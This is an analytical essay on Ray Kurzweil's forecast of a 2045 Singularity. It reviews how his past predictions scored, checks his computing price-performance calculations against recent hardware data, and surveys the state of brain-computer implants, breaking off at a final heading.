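# Ray Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in 2045

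## What did Kurzweil forecast, and how have his earlier dates turned out?

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer, forecasts that machine intelligence will change human life beyond recognition around 2045, a period he calls the Singularity. His inventions include a reading machine for the blind and a synthesizer that he built after a challenge from Stevie Wonder, according to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*. In 2024 his title at Google was Principal Researcher and AI Visionary. He predicts that machines will match people at intellectual work, that technical change will then outrun human understanding, and that people will merge with the machines, but the first prediction could come true without the other two.

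*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) traces the term "singularity" to the mathematician John von Neumann, who spoke in the 1950s of accelerating progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion". He argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a cleverer successor. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote of a "technological singularity" in a 1983 magazine article, and in a 1993 paper he tied it to the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence.

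### The same date with a different definition

In the 2005 book, Kurzweil defined the Singularity as a future period when "the pace of technological change will be so rapid", and its effects so deep, that human life changes irreversibly. *A singularity q + a* (Kurzweil, 2005), a set of questions and answers about the book, gives a more precise version in two stages. In the first, machines match human intelligence within a quarter of a century and then pass it, while tiny robots spread through human bodies and brains. Kurzweil called this stage "just the precursor". The Singularity comes when machines with access to their own design improve themselves in ever shorter cycles, until "unenhanced human intelligence will be unable to follow". He set the date at 2045 and wrote that the machine intelligence created in that year "will be one billion times more powerful than all ...".

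Kurzweil has never expected growth to become infinite. In both books he treats "singularity" as a metaphor, and the break in history exists only from the point of view of "unenhanced" people, those who have not merged with machines.

Nineteen years later, Kurzweil kept the 2045 date in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). The table compares the two versions of his forecast. Nanobots are hypothetical robots about the size of a blood cell or smaller, and the neocortex is the brain's outer layer, which is central to language, planning and abstract thought.

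| | In 2005 | In 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | 2029 | 2029 |
| Mature nanotechnology | 2020s | 2030s |
| Brain-to-cloud connection | Nanobots in the brain; by the 2030s the machine part of human thought predominates | Upper neocortex connected to remote computers in the 2030s |
| The Singularity | 2045 | 2045 |
| Size of the gain | Machine intelligence created in 2045 equals a billion times all human intelligence of 2005 | Human minds extended "many millions-fold" by 2045 |

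Kurzweil has changed only his date for nanotechnology, which is now about a decade later. He kept the dates for the developments that depend on it, which is odd because in both books nanotechnology carries the machines into the brain. The gap between mature nanotechnology and the Singularity therefore shrank from roughly twenty years in the first book to roughly ten in the second.

Kurzweil's definition has changed along with his emphasis. The 2024 introduction describes people merging with AI by expanding their brains with virtual neurons in the cloud, and says "This event is what I mean by the Singularity." In the 2005 questions and answers, an intimate merger of people and technology was part of the precursor to the Singularity. Elsewhere in the 2005 book, however, he called the Singularity the culmination of that merger, so the book already contained every element of the new definition.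 If by 2045 machines redesign themselves faster than anyone can follow, but nobody has a link from brain to cloud, the Singularity will have arrived according to the 2005 questions and answers but not according to the 2024 introduction.

The billionfold figure has also changed. In 2005 it was the ratio of new machine intelligence to the intelligence of all humanity. Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims the singularity will happen by 2045* (2017) includes a statement in which it is the factor by which people would multiply their own effective intelligence. By 2024 that factor was "many millions-fold". Even if every living person's intelligence expanded that much, the total would fall short of the original billion unless "many" means about a thousand. So the later forecast looks somewhat smaller in scale, and it seems to require greater changes to human brains.

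### How the earlier predictions scored

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil published long lists of predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. This was unusual for a futurist, and it let anybody check his predictions.

Kurzweil was also the first to publish a full score for his predictions. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 and marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups total 127 out of 147, the 86 percent that journalists have repeated. He called predictions "essentially correct" if he expected them to come true within a year or two, because he had specified decades, not years.

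Kurzweil interpreted his own predictions generously. He marked as correct the prediction that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry, citing evidence that included music players worn on sleeves and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He also marked as correct the prediction that most portable computers would have no keyboard, which is true if cameras and music players count as portable computers. The second reading is easier to defend than the first, because he had been describing devices that make phone calls, reach the web and give directions, and anyone who believed him in 1999 would have been well prepared for the smartphone. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* prints another self-assessment of the same book with a different total, in which he called 89 of 108 predictions entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, or 94 percent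 combined.

For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who writes about forecasting AI, split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade each on a five-point scale from true to false. His companion post describes the method in detail. Eighteen people offered to help, and nine of them produced 531 assessments. Each grader received the statements in a random order, so that nobody could pick the easy or ridiculous ones. Armstrong gave the predictions two extra years, until 2011, to come true, and told graders not to mark a prediction down for being trivial. He also told them to give ambiguous wording no benefit of the doubt and to judge each prediction by whether a reader in 1999 could have understood it and profited from it.

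The nine volunteers judged 42 percent of the statements true or weakly true and 46 percent false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through a volunteering site and free to choose which statements to assess, was harsher, judging 30 percent true or weakly true and 57 percent false or weakly false. Armstrong called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

Lateness can explain little of the gap between 86 and 42 percent, since Armstrong's two years of grace cover most of the predictions Kurzweil called essentially correct. Some of the gap comes from how predictions were counted. If three predictions depend on one that failed, counting them separately turns one miss into four and lowers Kurzweil's score. But most of the gap probably comes from words such as "common" and "typically", which the volunteers had to interpret without knowing what Kurzweil had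 meant by them. Neither score has a baseline, because nobody asked other forecasters in 1999 to fill in the same list. It is therefore hard to say how good 42 percent is, though it is clearly much better than choosing specific claims about the future at random.

Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 for the predictions about 2019, this time with 34 volunteers, 105 statements and 3,078 assessments. The results were considerably worse. The volunteers marked about half as plainly false and about a quarter as true or weakly true. They agreed unanimously on five predictions, all false, about virtual reality and projected images, such as three-dimensional pictures in routine phone calls or a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. Kurzweil had also expected carbon nanotube lattices to be a prevalent form of computer circuitry by then. He did better on privacy, where he foresaw both strong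 encryption and databases that record nearly every move a person makes. One reader of Armstrong's results noticed that Kurzweil overestimates change in hardware and biology and does much better on software. That pattern, if it holds, supports his date for human-level AI but weakens his forecast that humans will merge with machines.

Dan Luu reached a harsher figure in *futurist predictions*, grading a list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia and finding 7 percent accurate. Luu graded alone and used someone else's selection, so this figure deserves less weight than Armstrong's. The drop in accuracy from the ten-year list to the twenty-year list is probably the most useful result for judging the 2045 forecast, because Kurzweil made that forecast forty years ahead. A kinder reading of his record is that he predicts the right developments but dates them too early. Grading the 2019 list again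 in 2029 would test this.

### Longevity escape velocity

Kurzweil's date for longevity escape velocity has moved later since 2001. This is the point at which medical progress adds at least a year of remaining life expectancy for every year a person lives. In a 2001 essay that Luu quotes, Kurzweil expected to pass it "within ten years", which means by 2011. Luu notes that by 2016 the date was 2029. In June 2024 Kurzweil told the radio programme Science Friday that it would come between 2029 and 2035 (*‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*, 2024). *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (Gefen, 2026) reported that in July 2026, when he was 78, he put it at perhaps around 2032.

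Kurzweil's date of 2032 is the exact middle of the range he gave two years earlier, in 2024, so it isn't a delay, although it is three years after the early end of that range. His forecast had slipped before then, when the date changed from 2011 to 2029.

Kurzweil's own figures for the rate of progress are a bigger problem for his forecast than the dates are. In 2001 he wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year. In the Science Friday interview he put the current gain at about four months. Both numbers are rough, and Luu argues that the first was inflated, since American life expectancy was then rising by about 0.2 years annually. Taken at face value, though, they show the rate falling over 23 years, and the forecast requires it to triple within about a decade. Kurzweil replies that AI is only now turning biology into a matter of computing, with systems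 that can screen millions of possible treatments. The scientists in Gefen's report are interested but far from convinced, and most of the relevant work is still in cells, animals or early human trials.

### Human-level AI by 2029

Kurzweil's best-known date, 2029, has not yet arrived. He first gave it in 1999, when he predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by then. In that test, a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. He has not changed the date since. In the 2024 Science Friday interview, he made a second, broader prediction for 2029, that a computer will be able to do anything a human can.

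The first claim is the subject of a bet made in 2002, when the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) gives the stake as $20,000, and the proceeds go to charity under the terms in Kurzweil's *A wager on the Turing test* (2002). Three judges will each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, by text message for two hours per candidate. That makes 24 hours of interviews in all, according to the rules quoted in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, a page for people betting on the outcome. The Long Now Foundation, which administers the wager, will arrange the test, and no other Turing test can settle the bet.

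Machines have already passed an easier version of the Turing test. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports two randomised, preregistered experiments in which each participant chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then picked the human. When instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was picked 73 percent of the time. Meta's LLaMa-3.1, with the same instructions, was picked 56 percent of the time, which was statistically no different from the humans. The two baseline systems were GPT-4o, picked 21 percent of the time, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, picked 23 percent of the time. GPT-4o is a modern language model, so its failure to beat ELIZA suggests that five minutes of chat tests manner at least as much as intelligence.

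Kapor's judges will have at least 24 times as long with each candidate. Kurzweil has not claimed success on the basis of easier tests, either. On the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil* episode, he doubted that even fifteen minutes would be enough, and in 2014 he rejected the claim that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed. Forecasters on the site Metaculus, answering Barnett's (2020) question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, have put the chance of a pass under the wager's rules at 85 percent. Kurzweil wrote in 2010 that his vision will still be "essentially correct" if a computer passes in 2033, although Kapor will win the bet.

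The broader claim, about everything a human can do, is harder to judge because there is no wager or set of rules for settling it. Kurzweil again relies on the Turing test, writing in the 2024 book that a valid pass means a machine has mastered language and commonsense reasoning as people possess them. This argument depends heavily on what counts as valid. GPT-4.5 passed the five-minute version with the help of a persona, but few people would conclude from that alone that it could do any human job.

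Expert opinion has moved a long way towards 2029, the year Kurzweil gave in 1999 for human-level machine intelligence. He cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts, taken together, didn't expect it until around 2060. By May 2022, he reports, the consensus on Metaculus had come down to 2029, and it later dipped as low as 2026. This shift is a real success for Kurzweil, but agreement among forecasters doesn't establish that the date is right.

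He also expects progress to be uneven. In the 2024 book he argued that by the time a machine can pass for human, it will be far better than the best people in most fields and will have to hide it. Impressive results in single fields are therefore consistent with his forecast, but they don't establish when a machine will match people across the full range of intellectual work, because that depends on its weakest subjects.

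## How does he get from computing trends to the year 2045?

Kurzweil calculates his date for the Singularity from projections about computer hardware. He projects how much computing a fixed sum of money will buy, multiplies that by what the world spends on computers, and compares the result with an estimate of what all human brains can compute. The projection depends on a general claim about technology that he calls the law of accelerating returns.

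### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that evolution speeds up because each stage supplies tools for the next. He counts technology as a continuation of biological evolution. For example, engineers designed the first computers on paper and now use computers to design new ones. If better tools make the next tools arrive sooner, progress is exponential, meaning it multiplies by a constant factor each period instead of adding a constant amount.

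As computing becomes more cost-effective, people also invest more in improving it, so the growth rate itself rises. Kurzweil calls the result double exponential growth. A quantity growing this way takes less and less time to double, whereas the doubling time in ordinary exponential growth stays the same.

Progress in any single method of computing follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up and eventually levelling off. Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, gave the example of vacuum tubes, which engineers kept shrinking through the 1950s until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum. By then transistors already had a market in portable radios. Kurzweil claims that as a method matures, pressure builds for a replacement, which then begins its own S-curve, and that the series of S-curves adds up to a continuing exponential.

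He identifies five such methods, or paradigms, in computing since 1890: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the fifth. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace it.

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. It shows price-performance, which he measures as the calculations per second that $1,000 buys, adjusted for inflation. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but Kurzweil's line curved upwards. Price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000.

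Kurzweil makes the same claim about technical progress in general, and says its rate doubles every decade. With ten doublings, the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. This figure is hard to check because general progress has no unit of measurement. To set the date, he uses computing speed per dollar, which can be measured.

### The equations behind the curve

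The 2001 essay includes a small mathematical model. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t is time. The model makes two assumptions:

V = C₁W

dW/dt = C₂V

Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power because engineers use computers to design better ones. Together, these assumptions give dW/dt = C₁C₂W, where W is knowledge and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The solution is W = W₀e^(C₁C₂t), which is ordinary exponential growth with a fixed doubling time, so it can't explain why the doubling times on his chart get shorter.

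Kurzweil therefore adds N, the amount spent on computing, and assumes that it grows exponentially too, as N = N₀e^(gt). Knowledge now grows in proportion to all the computing that people buy:

dW/dt = C₂NV = kWe^(gt), where k = C₁C₂N₀

Dividing by W and integrating gives:

W = W₀ exp[(k/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]

This is a double exponential, since the exponent itself grows exponentially. V is proportional to W and follows the same curve.

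The solution printed in the 2001 essay is wrong. It has the form V = a(b^(ct))^(dt), and because raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, this equals a·b^(cdt²). Such a curve grows faster than an exponential but much more slowly than a double exponential. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, has a correct solution. The mistake did no damage to the forecast, because Kurzweil projected the future with a separate formula that he had fitted to his data:

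cps per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This one is a true double exponential. It gives about 2.5 billion cps per $1,000 for the year 2000. Its doubling time falls from four years in 1900 to just over fourteen months in 2000 and about eight months in 2045.

The model depends heavily on its assumption that knowledge grows in exact proportion to computing power. If dW/dt is proportional to W raised to a power slightly above 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date, as the appendix points out. If the power is slightly below 1, growth is slower than exponential in the long run. Kurzweil rejected the infinite case because matter and energy are finite and because a double exponential matched the trends he had collected. That is a reasonable way to choose a curve, but the model therefore summarises the twentieth-century data and gives little independent reason to expect the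 trend to continue.

### From brain capacity to a date

To turn computing power into a date, Kurzweil needs an estimate of the brain's capacity in the same units. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second (cps) per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ cps. In the 2005 book he used 10¹⁶ cps, his estimate for reproducing the function of every brain region. Simulating the details of every neuron and connection would take about 10¹⁹ cps, according to the appendix. Kurzweil mentioned in his questions and answers about the book that some estimates are a hundred times lower than his, which would mean 10¹⁴ cps. For all of humanity, he multiplies 10¹⁶ cps by ten billion people and gets 10²⁶ cps.

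AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a page by a research project on AI forecasting, reconstructs the rest of the argument from the book:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ cps.
2. By 2030 the world will spend at least $10¹² a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000.
3. Computers produced in one year of the early 2030s will therefore have a capacity of at least 10²⁶ cps, equal to all human brains.
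4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ cps, so one year's production will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil places the Singularity at the fourth step. He considered the early 2030s too early because intelligence would not yet have expanded profoundly enough. AI Impacts objects that he gives no clear reason why matching all of humanity every year would not transform the world but exceeding it a billionfold would. The billionfold threshold might work as an upper bound, by which something drastic should already have happened, but it is close to arbitrary as a prediction of one particular year. The calculation also does not measure whether people can still follow technical change, which is how Kurzweil defines the Singularity.

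AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil compares humanity with the computers made in a single year, when he should use all the computers in operation. This matters little, because if production doubles every year and nothing wears out, the total in operation is only twice the latest year's production, which shifts the date by one year. AI Impacts also points out that machines can be better than brains in some ways, such as accuracy, without being better overall, and that he never shows that software will be ready when the hardware is.

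A bigger problem is that the projected prices fall faster than Kurzweil's own formula allows. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ cps per $1,000 takes about 30 doublings, which means one every five to six months between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s. At one doubling a year, the rate he reported in 2005, the increase would take until the early 2060s. The formula gives only about 2.4 × 10²⁴ cps per $1,000 for 2045, roughly a fortieth of what the fourth step needs, so the appendix dates 10²⁶ to about 2049.

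His starting figures are also inconsistent. In the questions and answers, he expected $1,000 to buy a thousand brains' worth of computing by 2030, or 10¹⁹ cps, which is a hundred times the book's figure for the early 2030s. The book puts annual spending on computing at a little over $10¹¹, but its appendix gives "about one trillion dollars", ten times as much. Under fast exponential growth, a factor of ten or a hundred moves a date by only a few years, so these discrepancies don't ruin the forecast, but they do make the precision of "2045" misleading.

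### What a dollar has bought since 2005

Kurzweil's forecasts for the price of computing have already come due. In the questions and answers he expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ cps by 2020, and the appendix gave 2023. In the 2024 Science Friday interview he put the latest point on his chart at 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.35 × 10¹⁴ per $1,000. That is about 74 times short. (He also described the total increase since 1939 as 75 quadrillionfold, which doesn't match the two endpoints he gave. If the larger increase is right, the shortfall is about twentyfold.)

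Computing power per dollar has grown fast, but more slowly than he projected. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil wrote that a dollar in 2023 bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005. Doubling every year over that period would have given a factor of about 260,000. The actual increase is equivalent to doubling every sixteen months, the same rate he gives elsewhere in the book.

He also describes the chart differently now. In 2001 he presented its upward curve as a surprising discovery and added a second level of growth to his model because of it. In the 2024 book he calls the line "roughly straight", and in the interview he called it "absolutely straight". A straight line on the chart's logarithmic scale means ordinary exponential growth, with a constant doubling time. The newer chart starts in 1939, so it leaves out the slow early decades that helped to bend the old one, but that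 doesn't explain why the doubling time was one year in 2001 and is sixteen months now. By his own figures, the acceleration has stopped, at least for now, but he has kept the 2045 date, which depends on it.

Other researchers find slower growth still. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, accounted for new types of chip and cloud computing, and found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly but that the decline had slowed since the mid-2010s. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, earlier found that the price-performance of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, doubled every 2.46 years, or every 2.07 years for GPUs used in machine learning. Its newer data on AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025 show growth of 49 percent a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90 percent interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

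These figures aren't strictly comparable, partly because of numerical precision. A chip can perform more calculations per second if each uses shorter numbers, such as 8 bits instead of 32. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses theoretical peak speed at 32 bits and notes that AI training usually runs faster at lower precision. Epoch AI's newer series adjusts for precision by multiplying the number of operations by their length in bits. Kurzweil's unit, cps, does not, so a switch to shorter numbers can count as progress. That is partly fair for his purpose, because neural networks work well with short numbers. His 2001 projection already assumed the kind of calculations neural networks use, which he thought cost at least a hundred times less than conventional ones.

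Epoch AI's average for the end of 2025 is about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar. At eight bits per operation, that is roughly 1.75 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for $1,000, close to the latest point on Kurzweil's chart. His 2001 formula gives about 10¹⁷ for the same date, some 600 times more. The most cost-effective chip in the data, Google's TPU v6e, delivers about two and a half times the average per dollar, partly because Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners instead of at a market price.

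The shortfall looks much smaller with a lower estimate of the computing power a brain needs. If that is only 10¹⁴ cps, $1,000 already bought enough by about 2023, the year given in the 2005 appendix. Kurzweil told Science Friday that matching what people can do would take "about a trillion calculations per second", and that computers would get there in 2029. He probably meant a trillion per dollar, since his chart should reach that figure in the late 2020s. Either target is less demanding than 10¹⁶ cps for $1,000 by 2020.

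### Where the current rates lead

The table applies the same method to four assumptions about price-performance. All the calculations assume $1 trillion of spending a year and 10¹⁶ cps per brain. They are new, except for the 2049 date in the first row.

| Price-performance | One year's production equals all human brains | One year's production is a billion times all human brains |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's 2001 formula | 2026 | 2049 |
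| 10¹⁷ cps per $1,000 in 2032, then doubling every year | 2032 | 2062 |
| Kurzweil's latest figure, doubling every 16 months | 2036 | 2076 |
| Epoch AI's figure for late 2025, doubling every 1.7 years | 2041 | 2092 |

The choice of threshold moves the date by decades in every row. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that changing the brain estimate by orders of magnitude would shift his dates by "a relatively small number of years", and under his formula he was right. Brain estimates from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁹ cps put the billionfold point between 2044 and 2055. At Epoch AI's rate of growth, the same range covers 28 years. With 10¹⁴ cps per brain, the last row puts equality with humanity around 2030, but the billionfold point still comes only in about 2081.

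Total computing capacity has grown much faster than price-performance, because buyers are spending far more. Epoch AI's quarterly figures for AI chips add up to about $4 billion of spending in early 2023 and $60 billion at the end of 2025, a sixteenfold rise, while the performance a dollar buys rose only two and a half times. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant. Useful capacity may be growing faster. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for computing capacity.

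This partly supports Kurzweil, whose model includes rising investment, but spending can't make up the difference for long. If sales of AI chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year from their level at the end of 2025, one year's production would match 10²⁶ cps around 2034 and exceed it a billionfold around 2057. If price-performance kept improving at its current rate, these chips would cost about $20 trillion a year by 2034, and before 2040 the annual cost would exceed the size of today's world economy.

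If spending stays at $1 trillion a year, price-performance would have to double about every six months, instead of every twenty months as it does now, to reach the billionfold point in 2045. Kurzweil could answer that AI will soon speed up chip design, which is the feedback his law describes. The current rate doesn't rule that out, but the date would then depend on the strength of the feedback, which can't be determined from his twentieth-century data.

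The 2024 forecast, in which people extend their minds "many millions-fold", requires less computing power. If price-performance keeps doubling every sixteen months and a brain needs 10¹⁴ cps, $1,000 will buy about 125,000 brains' worth of computing in 2045, and a millionfold extension will cost around $8,000 per person. If a brain needs 10¹⁶ cps, it will cost $800,000. On the lower estimate, computing could therefore be cheap enough by 2045 without any new acceleration, but extending a mind would also require some way to connect the computing to a brain.

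## How would brains merge with computers, and how close is that?

In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, Kurzweil predicts that nanobots in the bloodstream will connect brains to computers in the late 2030s. They would enter the brain through its capillaries, the narrowest blood vessels, and wirelessly link its top layer to "additional digital neurons hosted in the cloud".

Kurzweil expects the nanobots, once in place, to exchange signals with individual neurons in the neocortex. In Fortune (2013), he described the neocortex as about 300 million pattern recognizers. Each is a module of roughly 100 neurons, according to a Cato Institute review of his 2024 book, and the modules form a hierarchy in which higher levels handle more abstract ideas. The simulated neurons would add levels above these. Because the cloud, unlike the skull, can keep growing, the artificial part would soon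 do most of the thinking. Kurzweil expects it to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part by the time the link exists.

Kurzweil's descriptions of the robots vary. Miles reported in *In The 2030s, Nanobots In Our Brains Will Make Us ‘Godlike’* that Kurzweil expected to make them from strands of DNA. In a 2024 interview that PC Gamer quotes, he describes them as "the size of molecules". He usually compares their size to that of a red blood cell, which is thousands of times wider than a small molecule, so these would be very different machines. He is forecasting what the device will do without having a particular design for it.

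### Why he prefers a link to a phone

Kurzweil told Fortune that smartphones are already "very literally brain extenders", so by his account a brain link would differ from a phone partly in degree. Phone users have to stop and type, but he told la Repubblica in *Today everyone talks about AI* (2024) that with a link, the brain could query the cloud without the person noticing, and the answer would appear "as if it were part of you".

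He also argues from biology. He writes that human ancestors gained more neocortex about two million years ago and "became humans" (quoted in Goodreads' *The Singularity Is Nearer Quotes*), and he expects a similar leap when people gain more of it in the cloud. A phone supplies answers without changing the mind that uses it, whereas extra neocortex might allow thoughts that nobody can have now. This is the better of his two arguments, although it extrapolates from a single case in which human bodies and societies also changed in many other ways.

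The merger is also why Kurzweil worries less about superhuman AI than many others do. When la Repubblica's interviewer asked about machines overtaking people, he replied that "It won't be an overtaking", because people will merge with AI instead of competing with it. But he expects human-level AI in 2029 and the brain-computer link in the late 2030s, and in his 2024 book he relies on superhuman AI to help engineer the link. So people would live alongside superior machines for most of a decade before they could merge with them. Even after the merger, if the artificial part of a mind has thousands of times the capacity of the rest, the person's aims survive only if that part shares them. Kurzweil does say that people must develop AI in line with human values, but then safety depends on those values, with little added by the merger.

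### What would have to work

Kurzweil argues at length that computing will be cheap and that the neocortex has a repeating structure which computers can imitate. He mostly assumes the nanobots, which he has already moved from the 2020s to the 2030s. Relying on superhuman AI to design them may prove reasonable, but it makes one forecast depend on another, and a cleverer designer would still need animal studies and human trials. The unsolved problems include these:

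- Capillaries are only about 5 to 10 micrometres wide. Red blood cells squeeze through by bending, but a rigid robot of the same size could get stuck and starve the tissue beyond it.
- The blood-brain barrier, a tightly sealed lining of the brain's blood vessels, keeps out most particles. Robots could stay inside the vessels, since nearly every neuron lies close to one, but they would then have to detect and send signals through the vessel wall.
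- The whole brain runs on about 20 watts, and a small rise in temperature can damage it. If one robot for each of the neocortex's roughly 16 billion neurons shared a single extra watt, each would have about 60 trillionths of a watt for sensing, stimulating and transmitting.
- Billions of foreign objects would have to stay in the brain for years without causing clots or inflammation, and doctors would need a way to remove faulty ones.
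- The system would have to read and write at an enormous number of sites. One site per pattern recognizer means 300 million.
- The computers would have to know what the signals mean, and send back signals that the brain can use.

In The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg*, the science writer Sam Kean disagrees with Kurzweil about what counts as "noninvasive." He also doubts that a brain could use a machine's thinking, since Kurzweil himself says IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson works in a way alien to human thought. Kurzweil can answer that his cloud neurons would imitate the neocortex, not Watson. Brains also adapt. People with cochlear implants, for example, learn to understand speech from a couple of dozen electrodes that stimulate the hearing nerve quite crudely. But they are relearning a sense that evolution had already wired into the brain, and nobody has shown that a brain can learn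 to use an added layer of abstract thought.

### Devices that travel through the blood

Researchers have made progress on getting electrodes into the brain through blood vessels. Synchron, an American company, threads a mesh of electrodes through a vein until it rests beside the motor cortex, the area that controls movement. This avoids open brain surgery, but Live in the Future, a site that follows the industry, notes that the mesh records from fewer neurons than electrodes that pierce the brain. In 2023 Charles Lieber's group at Harvard and its collaborators reported a much thinner probe that reached vessels under 100 micrometres wide in rats and recorded signals from single neurons through the vessel wall.

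Deblina Sarkar's group at MIT described the closest thing to Kurzweil's nanobot in *Nature Biotechnology* in November 2025. The group attached electronic devices about as wide as a cell to immune cells and injected them into the blood of mice. The immune cells carried the devices across the blood-brain barrier to an inflamed part of the brain. There, near-infrared light from outside the head powered the devices, which stimulated nearby neurons. This is an impressive answer to the problems of delivery and power. However, the devices went where the inflammation was, and they neither recorded from neurons nor sent out data, so most of the problems listed above remain unsolved.

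### What implants can do now

The leading human brain-computer interfaces are much larger devices that surgeons implant. Most only record brain activity, from areas that control movement or speech, and software works out what the person is trying to do. The table gives results for the main systems. The first three are academic, and their figures come from papers led by Francis Willett (2023), Sean Metzger (2023) and Nicholas Card (2025).

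| System | Electrodes | People | Speed | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, speech | 128 | 1 | 62 words a minute | 23.8% of words |
| UC San Francisco, speech | 253 | 1 | 78 words a minute | About 25% of words |
| UC Davis, speech | 256 | 1 | 56 words a minute in daily use | Under 1% of words in tests |
| Neuralink, cursor | 1,024 | Over 30 | Over 10 bits a second for the best users | Counted in the speed |
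| Synchron, cursor and clicks | 16 | 10 by 2025 | Roughly 1 to 2 bits a second | No comparable figure |
| Paradromics, speech | Hundreds of channels | First participant in June 2026 | Unpublished | Unpublished |

The UC Davis result is the most useful in practice. Casey Harrell, who has severe paralysis, used the system for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. *Brain Implant Lets Man With Severe Paralysis Speak in His Own Voice* (Cassella, 2026) describes him speaking on his own terms. He communicates at about a third of the normal conversational speed of around 160 words a minute.

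Paradromics (2026) reported that its first participant, a woman in her sixties with motor neuron disease, chose her own words and spoke to her grandchildren by phone. The company has also found distinct patterns for her attempted and imagined speech. Paradromics' *Clinical Study* page lists a speed of over 200 bits a second, 10 to 20 times the speed it lists for Neuralink. The Synchron figure in the table is derived from the same comparison. But Paradromics ran that benchmark before its first long-term human implant, so it measures how much information the hardware can carry, not how fast a person can communicate.

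Neuralink has come closest to healthy performance. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) puts ordinary mouse use at 8 to 10 bits a second and reports that several of the company's participants have exceeded that range, one of them within his first week. These are the company's best users at one narrow task, but the result is still remarkable for people who can't move their hands. In November 2026 Neuralink received permission for a pivotal trial in people with ALS, a disease that causes progressive paralysis, according to Dent's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (2026) notes that this permits a study but not sales. China had already approved a different implant, Neuracle's NEO, for sale in March 2026.

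Sending signals into the brain is less advanced than reading them from it. Cochlear implants restore some hearing, and experimental implants have produced sensations of touch and spots of light. Neuralink plans a vision implant called Blindsight. All of these replace a lost sense with a rougher version, and no implant has given a healthy person a new mental ability.

Brain implants also have far fewer electrodes than the 300 million Kurzweil needs. The first BrainGate participant had 96 in 2004 and Neuralink's first had 1,024 in 2024, a doubling about every six years. At that rate, reaching 300 million would take more than a century. In *2026 Annual Report*, McGill lists a much faster company plan, with over 25,000 channels by 2028. If Neuralink met that target and kept up the pace, it would reach 300 million around 2040. That is close to Kurzweil's date, but the projection is based on a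 plan rather than past results. Adding electrodes also makes it harder to keep them working. McGill reports that up to 85 percent of the threads shifted in early Neuralink surgery, although the software compensated and later operations secured the threads better.

### An earlier forecast about bandwidth

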